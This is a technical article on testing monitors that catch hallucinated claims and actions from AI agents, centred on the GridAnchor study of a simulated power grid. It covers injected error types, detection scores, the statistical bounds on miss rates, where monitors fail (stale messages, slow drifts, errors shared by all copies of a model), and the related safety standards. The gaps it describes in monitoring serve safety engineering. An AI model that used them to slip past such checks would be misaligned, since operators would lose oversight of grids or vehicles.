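The cost matters because a waterworks that closed its inlet at every alarm would never overflow, but it would not supply much water either.

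If engineers change the output, they don't have to model how the error arose in the sensors or the AI. Nascimento and colleagues did this by injecting errors between a simulated car's perception and its controller. But injected errors may not resemble real ones, and the researchers note that unrealistic faults do not give meaningful results.

A monitor trained on examples of errors also needs to be tested on a type of error that was withheld from its training. If its training included unit mistakes, a good result on unit mistakes shows only that it can detect an error its designers thought of. Testing it on a withheld type is the closest they can get to testing it on an unforeseen error, although they still had to think of that type.

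The monitor can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 framework for robots, lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, service interruptions and too many alerts as possible failures. It asks designers to specify what happens in each case, and to give every monitored condition a response and a deadline. A test can then cut the monitor's network connection or freeze the reading from one of its meters, and check whether the specified response happens in time.

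### Three AI agents on a simulated grid

Bahi and Masrur tested a complete chain of this kind in GridAnchor, their monitor for power grids. The simulated rural grid has 97 monitored connection points, called *buses*, at 20 kilovolts. Its customers use at most 10.6 megawatts, while its wind, solar and other controllable renewable plants can produce 45.7 megawatts, which pushes the voltage up. Without control, at least one bus would deviate from the nominal voltage by more than 5 per cent in 31 per cent of the year's 15-minute steps.

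Three AI agents work in sequence at each step. The first forecasts the consumption and the available renewable power at every bus. The second estimates the voltage at every bus from that forecast and a few measurements, since only 16 buses have voltage meters. The third is a small language model that dispatches the equipment in six zones, setting how much power the batteries absorb or release and how much renewable generation to *curtail*, or throttle. It also predicts the highest voltage and the total curtailment. None of the agents gives an uncertainty estimate.

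A power claim counts as a hallucination if it is wrong by more than 10 per cent of the device's rating, and a voltage claim if it is wrong by more than 1 per cent of the nominal voltage, or 200 volts. An action counts if it breaks an equipment limit, contradicts the dispatcher's own statement about its effects, or is in a format the system cannot read. It also counts if it leaves a bus clearly outside the voltage band when a safe action existed. Requiring that a safe action existed avoids blaming the dispatcher for situations that no action could have solved.

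Before injecting any errors, Bahi and Masrur counted those the agents made on their own. At half the nominal tolerance, 3.3 per cent of the load claims were hallucinations, compared with 0.46 per cent at the nominal tolerance and 0.016 per cent at double the tolerance. The forecaster was the same each time, so a hallucination rate means little without the tolerance used to measure it.

The error rate also depends on whether we count claims or messages. Of the forecaster's load claims, 0.46 per cent were false, but 17.3 per cent of its messages contained at least one false load claim, because each message contains almost 100 load claims. If the errors had been independent, about 36 per cent of the messages would have contained one, so the errors must tend to occur in the same messages.

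The researchers then injected eight types of error, including these:

| Injected error | Effect on the message |
|---|---|
| Invented value | A random value, typical of past data, replaces the claim |
| Unit or scale slip | The number is wrong by a constant factor |
| Sign inversion | A battery that should charge discharges instead |
| Stale message | The agent sends values from an hour or a day earlier |
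| Swap | Two buses or two zones exchange their values |
| Drift | An error in one zone grows slowly |
| False explanation | The dispatcher's stated voltage or curtailment does not match its action |

To keep the test data separate from the training data, Bahi and Masrur split every 28-day block of the simulated year into days for training, calibration, validation and testing, with unused days in between. On test days, each undisturbed step had a 10 per cent chance of starting an error that lasted between 15 minutes and an hour.

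### From residuals to a repaired action

GridAnchor first calculates how well the three messages fit the measurements and one another. It uses a simplified model of the grid:

$$v \approx v_{\text{ref}} + S_p\,(p - p_{\text{ref}}) + S_q\,(q - q_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $v$ stands for the voltages, $p$ for the power that each bus feeds into the grid, and $q$ for the reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltage. The matrices $S_p$ and $S_q$ give the voltage change at every bus per extra unit of $p$ and $q$, respectively, at any bus. If the forecast implies 1.02 times the nominal voltage at a bus and the estimator gives 1.00, the residual is 0.02, or 400 volts. Other residuals compare the estimates with the meter readings, the total forecast with the power measured at the substation, and the dispatcher's stated voltage with the voltage its action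 should produce.

A neural network turns the residuals into a suspicion score for each claim. Conformal p-values and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then determine which claims to flag. The network also predicts which agent caused the problem, and this prediction was correct in 82.2 per cent of the steps with an injected error.

The response works its way down the chain. GridAnchor replaces each flagged forecast with the last value that passed the checks, runs the estimator again, and replaces any estimates that still look wrong with its own reconstructions. It then asks the dispatcher once more. If the new answer fails too, GridAnchor looks for the action $u$ closest to the dispatcher's proposal $u_D$ that keeps the predicted voltages inside a narrowed band:

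$$\min_u\; (u-u_D)^T W (u-u_D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.95 + m \,\le\, v + S_p\,\Delta p(u) \,\le\, 1.05 - m$$

The matrix $W$ weights the change to each battery or plant, and $\Delta p(u)$ is the change in power that the action causes. The margin $m$ allows for errors in the voltage estimate and the grid model.

Bahi and Masrur first set the margin $m$ to 0.0017, a value derived from ordinary voltage estimates and intended to cover 95 per cent of the prediction errors. When the whole chain ran, it covered only 33 per cent of them, because repairs happen when the estimates are unreliable. Testing the repair program separately would not have revealed this problem. Bahi and Masrur then measured the errors at 319 repaired steps and raised the margin to 0.0067. On the test days this covered 95.6 per cent of the errors, although the share fell to 84 per cent while an injected error was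 affecting the forecaster or the estimator.

### How well it found the false messages

The main detection score, as in the tests of robot monitors, is the area under the precision-recall curve, and a perfect score is 1. GridAnchor scored 0.846. The best of six other detectors, an *autoencoder*, scored 0.837. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce normal messages and treats a poor reproduction as suspicious. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.014 to 0.032, so the test does not show which detector is better. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, GridAnchor caught 81.4 per cent of the false messages and the autoencoder caught 77.4 per cent.

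Among GridAnchor's rivals, a self-consistency check ended up with the best score. It recalculates each message with five separately trained forecasters and five estimators, and draws five answers from the dispatcher. It scored 0.830 at first. Nearly all its false alarms came from messages that an injected error had changed by less than the tolerance, so it had correctly detected changes that were too small to count as hallucinations. GridAnchor had an advantage because it was trained on labels based on the tolerances. When Bahi and Masrur gave the self-consistency check the same tolerances, its score rose to 0.874, although the difference from GridAnchor is again within the uncertainty.

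GridAnchor did better where physics ties the claims to measurements. It scored 0.967 on voltage estimates and 0.905 on the dispatcher's messages, compared with 0.826 and 0.705 for the self-consistency check with tolerances. The self-consistency check did better on forecasts, scoring 0.956 to GridAnchor's 0.856. Bahi and Masrur suggest combining the two. Both are fast enough for this grid, because the slower check takes a tenth of a second and the agents act every 15 minutes.

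All these scores depend on how common errors are in the test. In this test, 3.7 per cent of the scored messages were false, so at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about three in four of GridAnchor's alarms would be correct. If only one message in 10,000 were false, as in the earlier base-rate example, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

In steps without an injected error, GridAnchor flagged 5.07 per cent of correct claims, close to the nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. But among correct claims in the same step as a false one, it flagged 16.7 per cent. A false voltage at one bus also disturbs the residuals of its neighbours, so their scores no longer resemble those in the calibration data. In steps with at least one flag, on average 85 per cent of the flagged claims were correct. An operator can therefore treat an alarm as a reason to check the message, but should not delete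 every flagged number in it.

When the researchers removed another 20 per cent of the meter readings, the detection score stayed at 0.847 and the false-alarm rate at 4.9 per cent, probably because most of the residuals do not use those meters.

### Why stale messages and drifts escaped

GridAnchor scored only 0.224 on stale messages. The old values still agree with one another, and a grid often changes little in an hour, so the residuals stay small. A time stamp reveals a late message, but detecting old values sent under a new time stamp requires a second calculation from current data.

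The average score on drifts was 0.438. A slow drift produces residuals about as large as those of correct claims, so GridAnchor can recognise it only from how it develops over time. But some of the apparent misses were harmless. Even among the largest drifts tested, only 26.9 per cent of affected messages contained a claim outside the tolerance, and the monitor had learned to ignore the rest.

Withholding an error type from training changed the score on that type by less than 0.05 for six of the eight types. The exceptions were again stale messages, whose score fell from 0.17 to 0.04, and drifts, whose score fell from 0.90 to 0.24. The fall for drifts may overstate the effect of withholding them. Bahi and Masrur repeated the test only once for each type, and three versions of the full monitor scored anywhere from 0.12 to 0.90 on drifts, even though all three were trained on drifts.

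### What reached the grid

In the closed-loop test, the agents and the monitor controlled the simulated grid in three 16-day runs, each with about 126 injected errors. A *bus-step* is one bus during one 15-minute step.

| Protection | Detection score | Bus-steps outside the voltage band | Hallucinated actions per run | Energy curtailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 MWh |
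| Autoencoder | 0.837 | 0.0119% | 6.3 | 38.8 MWh |
| Self-consistency, without tolerances | 0.830 | 0.0009% | 0.3 | 40.1 MWh |
| Residual and chi-square tests | 0.576 | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Simulation of the grid | 0.458 | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Filter on every action, no detector | – | 0 | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0 | 0 | 32.7 MWh |

GridAnchor left no bus outside the voltage band. In the worst case without GridAnchor, a scale error by the dispatcher raised seven buses to as much as 1.067 times the nominal voltage. With GridAnchor, the highest voltage after the same step was 1.043 times nominal, the upper limit of the narrowed band.

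But the simpler detectors came very close. The figure of 0.0002 per cent is one bus in one step across all three runs. The grid simulation achieved this with the lowest detection score in the study's main comparison, while the autoencoder, with a much better score, let through 6.3 hallucinated actions per run.

One reason is that all the detectors used the same re-query and repair, with GridAnchor's margin, so the table largely reflects how well that response works. Another is that most false claims did no harm. Of 257 errors injected into the forecaster and the estimator, only three led to an unsafe action, and most unsafe actions came from the dispatcher's own errors. A detector can miss nearly every false forecast, as the grid simulation did, and still keep the grid safe if it recognises an action that would push the voltage too high. An engineer choosing between these detectors by detection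 score would have picked the autoencoder over the grid simulation, even though the grid simulation was better for safety.

The filter without a detector applies the repair calculation to every action. It was as safe as GridAnchor but curtailed 53 per cent more energy, because it narrows the voltage band even when the AI is right. It also cannot show the operator which agent failed. It may still be the better design where failures would do much more harm than lost energy, since it has no detector that could miss an error.

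None of the differences between GridAnchor and the other detectors was statistically significant over 16 days. The study was a simulation with no physical equipment. It used the same grid model to generate the data and to determine which claims were false, so an error in that model would not show up in the results. The dispatcher had 0.83 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a commercial language model, and a larger model may fail in other ways.

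### What a test without misses can prove

Suppose a monitor misses a share $p$ of hallucinations. The probability that it misses none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a miss, the miss rate could still be 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a miss. With one miss in $n$ trials, the bound is about $4.7/n$, so reaching one in 10,000 takes 47,000 trials. With two misses, it takes 63,000.

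If the engineers correct the monitor after a miss, they need new trials, because repeating the old ones would only show that the correction works on the cases that prompted it. Bahi and Masrur tried eight changes on validation days and kept four, raising the detection score from 0.764 to 0.851. The score on separate test days was 0.846, which suggests that the improvement was real.

The trials also have to be independent, which is harder to achieve than running many of them. A car that records ten frames a second collects 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. If the scene changes only every ten seconds, those frames count as about 300 independent trials, which give a bound of 1 per cent.

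The closed-loop grid test has the same difficulty. It had about 378 injected errors and no hallucinated action, which puts an upper bound of 0.8 per cent on the failure rate if every error counts as an independent trial. But the three runs used the same 16 days, and Bahi and Masrur treat the day as the unit in their own statistics. With 16 trials, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 17 per cent of days with a failure. The right bound probably lies between the two, since the injected errors differed from run to run.

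Even a very good bound may not be enough for a system that runs all the time. A system that produces ten outputs a second and hallucinates once in 10,000 outputs will hallucinate 3.6 times an hour. If a monitor misses one in 10,000 of those hallucinations, one will get through about every 2,800 hours. Across a fleet of 1,000 cars in constant use, one will get through about every 2.8 hours, though most will presumably be brief and harmless.

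*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) aims much higher. It discusses certifying a failure rate of at most one in a billion, $\delta = 10^{-9}$, with 99 per cent confidence. To calculate the number of trials in advance, it uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed average can be from the true one. This is a poor tool for rare failures. In its standard form it requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2\delta^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

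trials without a failure, while the formula for a clean result requires about 4.6 billion. Even that is realistic only in a fast simulation, and the result is then a statement about the simulator.

Such a bound holds only for the range of conditions tested. *Bounding the Black Box* also sensibly proposes that, while the system runs, the monitor start a fallback when a condition such as the weather goes beyond that range.

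### When injected errors differ from real ones

A bound also applies only to the mix of errors in the test. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of scale slips and 80 per cent of stale messages. If a tenth of the injected errors are stale messages and the rest are scale slips, it misses 8.9 per cent overall. The same monitor misses 40.5 per cent in operation if half of the errors there are stale messages. Engineers should therefore report results for each type of error. Establishing a bound of one in 10,000 for each of eight types takes 240,000 trials in total.

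The grid agents also made errors by themselves, and these were much harder to detect than the injected ones. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, GridAnchor flagged only 26.9 per cent of the natural errors in the load forecasts, because an error at one bus barely affects the measurements of the same step. When Bahi and Masrur counted natural errors alongside the injected ones, GridAnchor's detection score fell from 0.846 to 0.457 and the autoencoder's from 0.837 to 0.489.

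The self-consistency check catches injected errors more easily than natural ones. An injected error changes one message without affecting the five extra forecasters, so the comparison easily exposes it. A natural error often comes from training data that all the forecasters share, and the check flagged only 19.4 per cent of natural errors. Tests with injected errors will tend to overstate the performance of any method that relies on copies of the AI, unless the engineers also inject errors that affect all the copies.

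The best source of realistic errors is the AI system's history. Engineers can run the AI without giving it control over anything, compare its claims with what turned out to be true, and replay the errors in tests. This collection will be small at first and contain few dangerous cases, so it can only supplement invented errors.

### Testing again after a change

According to Bahi and Masrur, the alarm limits and the repair margin need recent, error-free logs. Engineers have to recalibrate both after any change to the grid's layout, the agents, the meters or the rule for replacing flagged values.

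They tested one such change by moving GridAnchor to a different grid with 122 buses. With its old calibration data, the false-alarm rate was 5.97 per cent instead of the nominal 5. After recalibration with data from the new grid, it was 5.01 per cent. Recalibration could not restore the detection score, which was 0.719, compared with 0.788 for a version trained on the new grid. A correct false-alarm rate after a change therefore does not show that the monitor still catches as many errors, so the engineers also have to repeat the injection tests.

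How much testing must be repeated after the AI changes depends on the monitor's design. A monitor that compares claims only with physical references gives the same result for a given false claim whichever AI produced it, so earlier trials with injected errors keep much of their value, although the new AI may make a different mix of errors. For a monitor that reads the AI's activations, testing has to start again, because a retrained network has different activations.

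Some changes are unplanned, such as sensors aging and customers installing solar panels. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends watching for gradual signs of a shrinking margin, such as a safety filter that intervenes increasingly often. In the grid test, GridAnchor repaired 6.4 per cent of the actions. If that share doubled over a few months of normal operation, operators would have good reason to recalibrate before any bus left the voltage band.

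### What the standards ask for

An assessor treats test results as one part of a larger argument. UL 4600, the US safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the safety case must cover a particular use in a specified environment. An upper bound from injected errors can serve as evidence for one claim in such a case, alongside the bound's assumptions about independence and error types.

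Two international standards for road vehicles cover the parts of the argument that concern hallucinations most directly. Under ISO 21448, the companion to ISO 26262, manufacturers test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in particular and describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO's summary of the draft lists safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, design measures that control failures, and the evidence for the overall argument. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an object-detection example but does not cover every requirement.

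For machinery and industrial plants, the work is less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that describes risks and methods, and its successor will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, these will cover AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The second is the arrangement of a verified controller behind an AI.

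In a paper for an international conference, the European aviation regulator, EASA (2026), says it expects evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operating domain, including robustness tests, performance monitoring and control over which version is in use. It suggests that authorities ask whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will notice deteriorating performance or changing data. It also wants the effort to match the risk. An AI tool whose output somebody verifies fully and independently may not need formal qualification, which gives developers a reason to build independent checks.

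| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the limits of a vehicle's functions | Published in 2022 |
| UL 4600, third edition | Safety case for autonomous vehicles | Published in March 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety, report | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI and functional safety, requirements | In preparation; comments on the draft of part 3 closed in April 2026 |
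| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Technical guidance, including advanced automation | Proposed in June 2026; comments closed in August 2026 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Developing and certifying aviation systems with machine learning | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

The last document, a joint project of SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has been delayed. When EUROCAE asked for public comments in August 2025, publication was planned for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists a target of the end of December, with the accompanying examples due in mid-2027. EASA's rules are also incomplete. Its November 2025 proposal sets out only a general framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to the individual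 areas of aviation, as Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. In the meantime, EASA recommends that authorities and applicants discuss new uses of AI early and without commitment, before applicants gather evidence that the authority may not accept.
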